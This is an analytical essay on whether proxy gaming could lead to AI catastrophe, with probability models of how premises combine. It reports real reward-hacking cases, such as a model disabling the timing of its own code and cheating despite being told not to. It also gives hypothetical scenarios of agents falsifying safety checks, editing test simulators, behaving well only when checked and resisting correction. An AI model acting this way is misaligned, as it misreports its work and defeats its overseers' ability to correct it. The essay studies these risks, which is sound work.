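# From proxy gaming to AI catastrophe: must every step go wrong, or is one of several routes enough?

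## What has to happen between gaming a proxy and a catastrophe?

AI developers train their systems by rewarding output that scores well on some measure. The measure usually stands in for something harder to assess directly, as user ratings do for helpfulness and passed tests do for working code. *Proxy gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well on such a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Some researchers argue that the same tendency in far more capable systems could end in *catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Gaming alone would not cause this, so the argument also depends on claims about what the system can do, how it behaves and how people respond. Much of the disagreement is about how those claims combine.

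In one well-documented case of proxy gaming, OpenAI's models took to putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality and a reward signal it had built to encourage that playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them, so the models learned to use such words. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts the episode as reward hacking, though the only damage was some odd prose.

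Other cases look more like cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR reports asking OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast piece of code. The model's program instead looked up the answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism needed to measure its speed accurately. When METR asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, o3 planned a hack in 80 per cent of runs, and the rate was the same when METR added the words "Please do not cheat."

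METR still called the behaviour "relatively benign (if annoying)", because the hacks were easy to spot and the resulting code usually failed visibly. Other models behave like o3. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it. Gaming is therefore common, but so far mostly harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a similar account of the earlier literature and adds that developers can typically fix a given case by changing the objective.

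### Five premises

Arguments from proxy gaming to catastrophe add some or all of five premises. The goblin case is a convenient test of each, because OpenAI has described both the fault and the fix.

*Affordances* are the access, tools and capabilities that let a system cause effects on the scale of the world. Usage varies a little. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" and treats capabilities and permissions separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international panel's review of the science, likewise separates a system's access and permissions from the importance of whatever it is connected to. The goblin habit had almost no affordances, however they are divided, because it only changed words in a chat window and in a coding assistant.

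A hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues has the same kind of fault with more reach. An electricity company gives a coding agent charge of the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. As gaming this is no cleverer than what o3 did, but the code controls a power grid, and the likely result is a huge blackout. (For Marklund and colleagues that is already a "catastrophe", since they use the word for any result worse than a set threshold, which lies no higher than the value people could expect from an agent that knew nothing. It is a long way from extinction.)

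An *irreversible act* is a single act whose harm nobody can undo. A stray mention of a goblin does no such harm. The premise would hold in that case only if the misdirected reward had pushed the coding assistant into something like wiping the only copy of a company's records. A catastrophe would require a far larger act, such as the release of an engineered pathogen.

*Correction-resistance* is behaviour by an AI system that hinders people from changing it or shutting it down. Ordinary accidents don't involve it. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up. There was no resistance in the goblin case either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, and it reports no obstruction from the models. It even published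 a command for users who want the goblins back. A model would have been resisting correction if, for example, it had dropped the creature words whenever staff were checking and resumed them afterwards. The o3 result doesn't show correction-resistance either. A model that ignores "Please do not cheat" is disobedient, but its developer can still retrain it or switch it off.

*Goal persistence* means that the flawed goal or habit survives further training and carries over to new settings. The goblins do show this on a small scale. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI then used some of the models' own answers, including ones that mentioned creatures, as examples in later training. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more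 often than GPT-5.4 had. However, the catastrophe arguments require the persistence of something that steers a system's plans, and the goblins are weak evidence for that because they were a verbal tic.

*Failed fixing* means that people do not stop or repair the problem in time, for whatever reason, such as inattention, cost, commercial pressure, or concealment by the system. Unlike correction-resistance, which is about the machine, this premise is about people, who can fail even when the machine does not resist correction. In a small, low-stakes example, OpenAI saw the rise in goblins in November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming. By the time it found the cause, training of GPT-5.5 had already begun, and the company had to rely on an added instruction to suppress them.

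Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any one failure after finding it, but argue that a very capable system has too many possible failures for anyone to list and exclude in advance. METR warns that if developers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward whatever cheating the monitor misses.

The goblin case therefore meets one premise, partly meets another and fails to meet three, so an AI fault can be trivial even if it persists and isn't fixed promptly.

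### Two kinds of "irreversible"

In this debate, a catastrophe is irreversible by definition. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which no recovery is possible, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. All three are permanent, so every path to catastrophe has to involve irreversible harm. A disaster that people could contain, even at enormous sacrifice, does not count, however many people it kills. Stix and colleagues class such a disaster as "bounded" loss of control.

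A catastrophe can happen without an irreversible act. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version in which institutions hand more and more decisions to automated systems. Each handover may be sensible, and people could reverse it at the time. Control is lost permanently only when people have also gradually lost the means of taking it back. An irreversible act can also happen without a catastrophe. Wiping the company records, for example, is permanent but not catastrophic.

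Someone who doesn't separate the system's action from the permanence of its outcome will count the same doubt twice, first when asking whether the system does something nobody can undo and again when asking whether the outcome is permanent. Permanence also needs its own argument. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, even a failure to recover by a given date would not establish it; one has to explain why recovery would remain impossible.

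### "And", "or" and "given that"

The premises combine according to elementary probability, as an everyday example shows. Suppose a woman comes home without her key but can still get in if either her flatmate or a neighbour with a spare key is at home. To be locked out in this way, she must have forgotten the key (A), the flatmate must be out (B), and the neighbour must be away (C). This is a *conjunction*, meaning that every condition has to hold. If she forgets her key on one evening in ten, the flatmate is out on three in ten, and the neighbour is away on two in ten, multiplying the three figures gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or six evenings in a thousand.

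That calculation is right only if the three events are *independent*, meaning that the truth of one does not change the probability of another. They may well not be, because flatmates and neighbours both tend to go away at weekends. Perhaps the neighbour is away on half of the evenings when the flatmate is out, though on only two in ten evenings overall. We then need the *conditional probability* of C, which is its probability given that A and B are true. The result is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, so the risk is two and a half times as large, though no single event has become more frequent. The weekend is a *common cause*, a single fact that makes both absences more likely.

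The general formula is the *chain rule*:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule holds for any events, dependent or not, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each is conditional on the steps before it. It is an error to multiply separately estimated probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki use a two-step version. They multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale disaster by the probability of a permanent endpoint given that disaster, which gives the probability of reaching the endpoint through a disaster. They then add a separate term for endpoints reached without such a disaster, as in the gradual handover.

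That added term introduces an "or". The woman may also be locked out because the lock has jammed, and then it makes no difference who is at home. Being locked out is now a *disjunction*, because it happens if either the lock jams or the other three things all go wrong. These are two *routes* to the same outcome. A route is a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the outcome, but would not be enough if any one were removed. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the online discussion site EA Forum, gives the basic bounds: a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable member, and a disjunction is never less probable than its most probable one. It adds that real disasters usually mix the two forms.

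*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out such a mixture explicitly. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper examines an extreme form of it, in which virtually any goal, pursued to the limit, would lead to human extinction. The argument for this has four requirements, and all of them must hold. The first three are that people specify their values imperfectly, that a badly specified goal gives a system reason to disrupt its environment, and that enough disruption kills everyone. The fourth is that restrictions on the system fail, which could happen in any one of four ways. The system might act through people and organisations, build copies or tools that the restrictions do not cover, disable the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on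 whether the argument succeeds. To refute it, a reader would have to rule out either one of the first three claims or all four ways the restrictions could fail.

### Why the arrangement matters

Most sceptics accept that AI systems game proxies, but doubt that a system which cheats on a coding test will also acquire worldwide reach, resist correction, keep its flaw through retraining and outlast every attempt at repair. They argue that each further condition can only lower the probability of catastrophe. Those who are more worried answer that catastrophe does not require all of these conditions, since some can substitute for others, and that the conditions may tend to occur together.

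Empirical evidence has not settled the question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available tests, finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, but explicitly attributes this to immature evaluation methods rather than low risk. Kovarik and colleagues remark that nobody should test the hypothesis of extinction by experiment without already being confident that it is false. With so little evidence, an estimate depends heavily on how its author arranges the premises.

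At one end of the range of views, Carlsmith builds a chain of six premises, from the feasibility of powerful planning systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, with each conditional on the ones before it. At the other, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that survival requires a long list of things to go right, so failure at any of many points can lead to ruin.

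Critics say that multiplying the probabilities of many stages gives a misleadingly low estimate, an error that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. In a comment on Soares's essay, a reader called titotal made the opposite complaint, that Soares had treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue system would defeat humanity and had not even listed this as a premise. The reader added that an AI might well do things people do not want without causing human extinction.

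## Must all five premises hold, or can one replace another?

We can test whether a premise is necessary by supposing it false and checking whether a catastrophe could still happen. A single coherent story of such a catastrophe is enough to show that the premise is unnecessary, even if the story is very unlikely.

Someone who thinks that all five are necessary has a plain chain in mind:

affordances AND irreversible act AND correction-resistance AND goal persistence AND failed fixing

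A sceptic can refute an argument of that form by refuting just one premise. Sienicki and Sienicki object to a numerical version of it, in which an analyst scores each factor between zero and one and multiplies the scores, so that a single zero brings the whole risk to zero. They argue that anyone who uses such a rule has to justify it for the particular pathway, because different pathways depend on different factors. In their own scheme, the danger from an AI system acting on its own depends on seven factors, including its autonomy and strategic competence, while the danger from human misuse depends on only four, since a malicious user can do the planning.

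### One act and no persisting goal

Goal persistence may not be necessary, because a flaw could do enough harm before the next round of training removes it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI system need not stay active while a disaster unfolds. A single action might bring down part of an electricity network, and with it the communications that repair crews depend on. Slow repairs then prolong both failures, which can spread to food distribution and health care. The failures would continue even if the developer deleted the model within the hour, so the system needs no lasting goal and does not have to resist deletion.

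An AI also does not have to intend a catastrophe to cause one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control as caused by a single AI agent competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe, whether or not that was its aim.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that an accident could end in extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how an AI could kill every human being. They judged that nuclear weapons would not do it, because some people would probably survive even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads went off. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.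 A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team did find that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI could hardly produce that much in a single act, because it would have to run a large industrial programme and hide it from international monitors.

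Vermeer concludes that extinction would require an AI to have four things together: an objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and cover for it, and the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed. If he is right, one act is not enough, because killing the last survivors would take further action and a lasting goal. That is a serious objection in the case of literal extinction. The claim that the AI must have extinction as its objective is less well supported, because Vermeer's team assumed that objective from the start. They asked only whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed, and did not examine extinction as a side effect of some other goal.

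*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI in control would not need to hurry, because humans would probably never regain control and the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That may well be true, but an AI that stays in control and keeps pursuing its plans has a persisting goal, so the argument doesn't show that a single act would be enough. A single act might start a catastrophe, but completing it would take something further, unless the act also destroyed the survivors' ability to recover.

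### A system that nobody can afford to remove

Correction-resistance is easier to do without. People may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but still leave it running because a hospital or a port can't work without it. This dependence can make the gradual handover that Sienicki and Sienicki describe hard to reverse, even though the AI does nothing to defend itself.

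Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, tells the story of such a handover. The people involved know that it is risky, but they have already built a great deal around the systems, which bring in profits and, for the time being, work very well. Sotala also imagines an AI that officially only gives a company advice. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, and the AI is in effect in charge without ever having escaped. (In a longer version, the AI also writes code that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. At that point it is no longer a purely passive system.)

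Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a more recent reason to consider catastrophes in which AI does not resist. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), he describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its spirit, or break common-sense limits to finish a task. He thinks models mostly do not pretend to do a task while pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. If so, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another without much fear that they will collude. Barak does not rule out that scheming will emerge in more capable systems. He also warns that bounded misalignment could by itself do extreme harm once people use AI in high-stakes settings.

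Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes very badly, it will be because of a "hot mess", a combination of problems with no single cause. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Construction of data centres slows, computing power runs short, and inequality grows. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the US government panics and reserves the best models for national security and for research inside the labs. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

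No AI system in this story has to resist correction, but proxy gaming has almost no part in it either. Misaligned models appear only briefly, when they act outside the labs without permission and so reveal how capable they have become. The story is good evidence that an AI disaster scenario can be coherent without any AI resisting correction, but it gives little support to an argument that starts from proxy gaming.

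### One failure counted twice

The premise that people fail to fix the problem is necessary in a rather trivial sense, because any catastrophe that happens is one that nobody stopped. It is more useful to ask why they fail, and one possible reason is that the AI resists being fixed.

Suppose a saboteur cuts a car's brake lines and the car fails to stop at a junction. An analyst estimates the chance of cut brake lines and the chance that a car fails to stop at one in a hundred each, and multiplies them to get a one in ten thousand chance of both. The analyst has counted one failure twice, because a car with cut brake lines will almost certainly fail to stop. The chance of both things happening is therefore close to one in a hundred.

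An analyst can make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a chain lists "the system successfully resists correction" and then "people fail to fix it". If the analyst estimates each probability separately and multiplies them, the product is too low. The chain rule requires the probability that people fail to fix the system *given* that it successfully resists correction. That probability is one, because successful resistance means that the system has defeated the attempts to fix it.

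Resistance may fail. For example, a model might try to copy itself to an outside server, but the connection could be blocked. An analyst can therefore use two figures, one for the chance that the system resists and one for the chance that its resistance defeats the people trying to correct it. The analyst can't then add a third discount for the chance that the fix fails.

A chain that requires the AI to resist being fixed also leaves out cases where fixing fails while the AI is entirely passive, perhaps because nobody notices the fault or because everybody depends on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that recognises a risk but deploys the system anyway because it expects its competitors to go ahead. To cover such cases, the two links in the chain have to become alternatives: either the AI successfully resists, or fixing fails for other reasons.

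### Large affordances, or many small ones

Affordances are the hardest premise to remove, because a system with no influence on the world cannot cause a catastrophe. But Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without outdoing humans at everything, if it had enough ability in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How much is enough depends on the world's defences. Authority can also make up for a lack of ability, since anyone who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. Even a system that only produces text can have large effects if people act on what it writes.

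Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many AI systems could together bring about a catastrophe even if none had much reach alone. She calls this the "accumulative" hypothesis and contrasts it with a "decisive" one, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. That event is usually attributed to a single superintelligent system whose influence spreads quickly through every part of the economy. In the accumulative version, many systems cause smaller disruptions in different places. These disruptions interact and gradually weaken society, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

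Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals have turned insecure household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse, mistrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

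A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. If so, whether an act is irreversible depends partly on the condition of the world when it happens, and other systems may have caused that condition. The systems in Kasirzadeh's story have large affordances when combined, but apart from whatever carried out the cyberattack, none of them needs large affordances of its own.

So the affordances premise is strictly necessary only if it is about all the AI systems involved, taken together, rather than one system with worldwide reach. But read that way, it is close to a truism, since AI can't cause a catastrophe unless it is able to.

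Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without permanently ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect trouble to spread but a weak reason to expect permanent damage, and economies did recover from the pandemic. Several parts of her story, including the fabricated media and bioterrorism, involve human misuse rather than proxy gaming. They show that small harms can add up, but anyone arguing from proxy gaming would have to show that it produces enough such harms.

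### A structure with three routes

These cases suggest a different arrangement of the premises. It is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed above proposes it in this form. The first step is to replace resistance and failed fixing with the alternatives already given:

successful resistance OR fixing fails for other reasons

Either of these leaves a faulty system in place, but that matters only if the fault itself lasts. Goal persistence therefore has to join them:

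goal persistence AND (successful resistance OR fixing fails for other reasons)

An irreversible act can do its damage without any of this, so it goes in as an alternative to the whole expression. All of the possibilities need affordances, at least in the collective sense, and these stay outside the brackets:

affordances AND [irreversible act OR (goal persistence AND (successful resistance OR fixing fails for other reasons))]

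When the brackets are multiplied out, they leave three routes:

- the one-act route, which needs affordances and an irreversible act;
- the resistance route, which needs affordances, goal persistence and successful resistance;
- the human-failure route, which needs affordances, goal persistence and a failure to fix the system for some reason other than resistance.

In a hypothetical example of the one-act route, an agent runs an automated laboratory that develops vaccines, and the company rewards it for producing promising candidates quickly. To work faster, the agent skips a containment check and records it as done, much as o3 disabled the timing of its own code. A dangerous virus escapes. The staff easily shut the agent down that afternoon, but by then people are carrying the virus around the world. This becomes a catastrophe, and not only a terrible pandemic, if the virus kills everyone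 or leaves the survivors permanently unable to direct their own future, and Vermeer's objection is strongest here.

The resistance route could begin at an AI company that uses its best model to help train the next one and rewards that model for its successor's test scores. The model learns to tamper with the tests. When engineers retrain it, it behaves well while they are checking, and it passes the habit on to a successor that is better at concealment. Eventually the successors control the computers that the engineers would need to stop them. The scenario *AI 2027* has a similar plot, in which each generation of models helps build and align the next, and one of them deceptively makes its successor even less trustworthy. Barak finds this much more realistic than stories that depend on a sudden leap in ability. He still thinks the experience of recent years makes it less likely, and he expects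 that there would be warning signs.

On the human-failure route, the AI systems don't have to outwit anyone. Suppose that several governments let AI systems run their ports, benefits offices and hospital admissions, and reward them for high satisfaction scores. The systems learn to raise the scores by steering dissatisfied people away from the survey. Officials find out and try some retraining, but the systems keep doing it. Fixing the problem would require taking the systems out of service, but the staff who used to do the work have gone, and each department waits for another to go first. The systems take over more decisions every year, until no institution is left that could take those decisions back.

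### Where a critic could redraw it

Joining conditions with "and" or "or" makes a claim about the world, and that claim is easy to get wrong. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a *fault tree* for a takeover by a self-improving AI. Engineers use fault trees to trace how separate failures could combine to cause an accident, for instance at a nuclear power station. A catastrophe requires all six conditions near the top of this tree: the AI must be possible, people must build it, containment must fail, human attempts to make its goals safe must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting on its goals. Lower down, the tree has many alternatives, such as several ways to build the AI and several ways for containment to fail.

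Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if the later attempt to confine it fails, but in the next sentence they restate this as a case where the AI grows superintelligent *and* nothing contains it. "And" is correct because the second barrier backs up the first, so both have to fail. Using "or" makes the defences look much weaker than they are. In their list of measures that might keep an AI's goals safe, they label two of the connections "AND/OR?" because they do not know which is right.

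The three-route structure can be revised in the same way. A critic who agrees with Vermeer would move goal persistence outside the inner brackets for extinction, since somebody or something has to carry it through to the end. The one-act route would then apply only to a permanent loss of control.

A second change would be to add a premise about how dangerous the flaw is. A flaw that persists despite attempts to fix it leads to catastrophe only if it would do enormous harm at scale. OpenAI's models could go on mentioning goblins indefinitely, everywhere they are used, without causing a loss of control. Both the resistance route and the human-failure route depend on the assumption that the flaw is dangerous enough, without any argument for it, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for one.

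Other changes would make catastrophe easier to reach. If Marklund and colleagues are right that nobody can rule out every failure in advance, each round of retraining might remove one flaw and introduce another. People could then lose control through a series of different flaws, so the human-failure route would require only that new flaws keep appearing, even if no single goal persisted.

Resistance and human failure can also work together. Suppose people have four months to repair a system. The system conceals its fault for two months, and the company then spends three months arguing about what to do. Neither delay alone would have been fatal, but together they take five months. To include this case, the structure would need another route that contains both resistance and human delay. The two contribute separately here, so listing both does not count one failure twice.

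### Possible routes and probable ones

Sotala prefers to list alternatives partly because critics can fairly complain that any single scenario has too many "burdensome details". A list only partly addresses that complaint, because each scenario has its own details. Adding a route can't lower the total probability, but it may barely raise it. The vaccine laboratory scenario, for instance, is easy to describe but requires an agent with unsupervised access to dangerous viruses, a safety check that the agent can falsify, and a virus far worse than any in history. Even a thousand such scenarios could add up to a small risk, particularly if many are variants of the same one.

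Each route therefore needs its own evidence, and Sienicki and Sienicki also ask for evidence at each step, including permanence. If a model evades shutdown in a laboratory test, for example, that is a reason to take the resistance route more seriously, but it is not evidence about whether hospitals could manage without AI. A more relevant test for the human-failure route would be to switch off a hospital's AI systems for a week and see whether the staff could cope.

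The routes also differ in what it would take to close them. Proof that AI systems, even taken together, will never have large affordances would close all three, whereas proof that they will never resist correction would close only the resistance route. Reliable ways of working without AI would help against the human-failure route but do little about a virus that had already escaped.

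## How much does the structure change the probability?

Suppose that each of the five premises has a probability of 0.5 and, for now, that they are independent. The figure is illustrative. Because it is the same for all five, any difference between the results comes from how the premises combine.

Five coins can land in 32 equally likely ways. If a catastrophe requires all five premises, only one of the 32 produces it:

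0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or 3.1 per cent

If any one premise were enough, only the combination in which all five are false would be safe:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96875, or 96.9 per cent

This second structure gives a useful upper limit on the probability, but hardly anyone would defend it, because it implies that the goblin habit could cause a catastrophe just by persisting.

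The AND/OR structure with three routes falls between the two. In that structure, resistance counts only if it succeeds, and failed fixing means a failure for some other reason. The calculation starts from the innermost brackets:

- successful resistance or another failure to fix: 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75
- and goal persistence: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375
- or, instead of all that, an irreversible act: 1 − (0.5 × 0.625) = 0.6875
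- and affordances: 0.5 × 0.6875 = 0.34375, or 34.4 per cent

That is 11 of the 32 combinations. Catastrophe is eleven times as likely as it was when all five premises had to hold, though no premise has become more likely. *Perturbative methods for mostly monotonic probabilistic satisfiability problems* (2022) proves that when equally likely, independent events combine only through "and" and "or", the resulting probability lies between the probability that all of them occur and the probability that at least one does. For five premises at 0.5, it can therefore be anywhere from 3.1 to 96.9 per cent, depending on the arrangement.

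The probabilities of the three routes can't be combined as if the routes were separate, because all three need the same affordances and two of them need the same persisting goal. The one-act route has a probability of 0.25, and the other two have 0.125 each. Adding these gives 50 per cent, and treating the routes as independent gives 42.6 per cent, but both figures are too high. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) avoid this error by calculating any shared step directly instead of combining the totals for whole routes. A forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes how a related error, adding up many routes that are each slightly overestimated, can make almost any outcome look likely.

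The structure also affects how much eliminating a premise would reduce the risk. Suppose engineers made AI systems incapable of resisting correction, and the other four premises stayed at 0.5. If all five premises are necessary, the risk falls to zero. In the AND/OR structure it falls only from 34.4 to 31.3 per cent, because people can still fail to fix a system that doesn't resist. Eliminating goal persistence would reduce it to 25 per cent, and eliminating irreversible acts to 18.8 per cent. Only eliminating affordances would reduce it to zero. Two people who assign the same probabilities but assume different structures could therefore disagree about whether research on shutdown deserves much money.

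### If nobody knows how the premises are related

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, even with only two events. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Kreinovich and Baral, 2016) gives the example of two events that each have a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.25. If they always happen together, it is 0.5, and if one happens exactly when the other does not, it is zero.

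For any number of events, the *Fréchet bounds* give the range of possible answers when we know each probability but nothing about how the events are related. For *n* events, they are:

max(0, sum of the probabilities − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them) ≤ smallest single probability

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one of them) ≤ min(1, sum of the probabilities)

*Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) contains proofs of both lines in a more general setting. The upper limit for "all of them" holds because whenever all the events happen, the least likely one happens too. The lower limit comes from counting failures. Suppose five premises each have a probability of 0.9, so each is false in 10 per cent of cases. Even if no two are ever false in the same case, only 50 per cent of cases contain a false premise. All five are therefore true in at least 50 per cent of cases.

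If each of the five premises has a probability of 0.5, their probabilities sum to 2.5. The probability that all five hold is then between max(0, 2.5 − 4) = 0 and 0.5. The probability that at least one holds is between 0.5 and min(1, 2.5) = 1.

Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, describes these ranges as the best possible, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more information, and notes that Hailperin extended the method to every structure that can be built from "and", "or" and "not". For the AND/OR structure above, the range is again 0 to 50 per cent. The risk is zero if, for example, AI systems have large affordances only in futures where they neither commit an irreversible act nor have a persisting flawed goal. It is 50 per cent if, in every future, the five premises are either all true or all false. So the AND/OR structure can never be less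 risky than the plain chain, but we can't tell from the premises' individual probabilities whether it is riskier.

The lower limit on the probability of a conjunction is often worthless in practice. For five premises, it is zero unless their average probability is above 80 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which aims to certify the reliability of teams of AI agents, calls such a figure "right and useless". The upper limits can be much more informative, especially for a sceptic. If each of the five premises had a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one held could not exceed 5 per cent. Anyone who gives the affordances premise a probability of 2 per cent can cap the whole AND/OR structure at 2 per cent, however probable the other four premises are.

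Knowing how often each pair of premises is true together would help, but it would not be enough to determine how often all of them are true. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each work 60 per cent of the time, while any two of them both work 46.5 per cent of the time. These figures are consistent with all three working 39.2 per cent of the time, but also with all three working only 33.0 per cent of the time.

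### One fact behind all five premises

Premises might be true together because they share a common cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a model of this kind that Eckhardt and Lee first developed for software. Programs written by separate teams from the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Ghanem applies this to one AI model that writes code and another that checks it. The probability that the first introduces a flaw and the second misses it is the product of the two separate probabilities plus a *covariance*, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one model are also hard for the other.

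A simple version for the five premises has two possible worlds, which we consider equally likely. In the "hard" world, AI is difficult to keep safe, and each premise has a probability of 0.9. In the "easy" world, each has a probability of 0.1. Each premise still has an overall probability of (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, but the probability that a given pair of premises both hold is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 under independence. The difference of 0.16 is the covariance.

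Within each world the premises are independent, so we can repeat the earlier calculations for each world and take the average. If all five must hold:

(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2 = (0.59049 + 0.00001) ÷ 2 = 0.29525, or about 29.5 per cent

If any one is enough:

[(1 − 0.1⁵) + (1 − 0.9⁵)] ÷ 2 = (0.99999 + 0.40951) ÷ 2 = 0.70475, or about 70.5 per cent

In the hard world, the four steps of the AND/OR structure give 0.99, 0.891, 0.9891 and finally 0.8902. In the easy world, they give 0.19, 0.019, 0.1171 and finally 0.0117. The two final figures average about 45.1 per cent.

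| Structure | Possible range | Independent premises | Hard world | Easy world | Average of the two worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must hold | 0–50% | 3.1% | 59.0% | 0.001% | 29.5% |
| AND/OR structure | 0–50% | 34.4% | 89.0% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Any one is enough | 50–100% | 96.9% | 99.999% | 41.0% | 70.5% |

To see why the extremes move towards each other, imagine 1,000 possible futures. Each premise is true in 500 of them, whether or not there is a common cause. If the premises are independent, all five are true in about 31 futures, and none are true in about 31. With the two worlds, both numbers rise to about 295, because the true premises are bunched together in the same futures. The extra futures where all five are true make the conjunction more likely, while the extra futures where none are true make it less likely that at least one premise holds.

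The AND/OR structure includes both kinds of connection, so bunching lowers the probability at some steps and raises it at others. It lowers the probability of "successful resistance or another failure to fix" from 75 to 59 per cent. Once "and goal persistence" is added, bunching raises the probability from 37.5 to 45.5 per cent. After the next "or", it lowers the probability from 68.8 to 55.3 per cent, and after the final "and", it raises the overall probability from 34.4 to 45.1 per cent. Bunching does not always raise the overall probability. If affordances were certain, the calculation would end at the third step, and the common cause would make catastrophe less likely.

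Positive dependence therefore makes the structure matter less. The gap between the two extremes shrinks from 94 percentage points to 41, and the AND/OR structure goes from eleven times as risky as the plain chain to about one and a half times as risky. If the dependence were perfect, with every premise true in the hard world and false in the easy one, all three structures would give 50 per cent, and the outcome would depend only on which world we live in.

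A weak common cause makes much less difference. If each premise has a probability of 0.6 in the hard world and 0.4 in the easy one, the three results are 4.4, 35.1 and 95.6 per cent, close to those for independent premises. Anyone who appeals to a common cause therefore has to show that it changes the premises' probabilities a lot.

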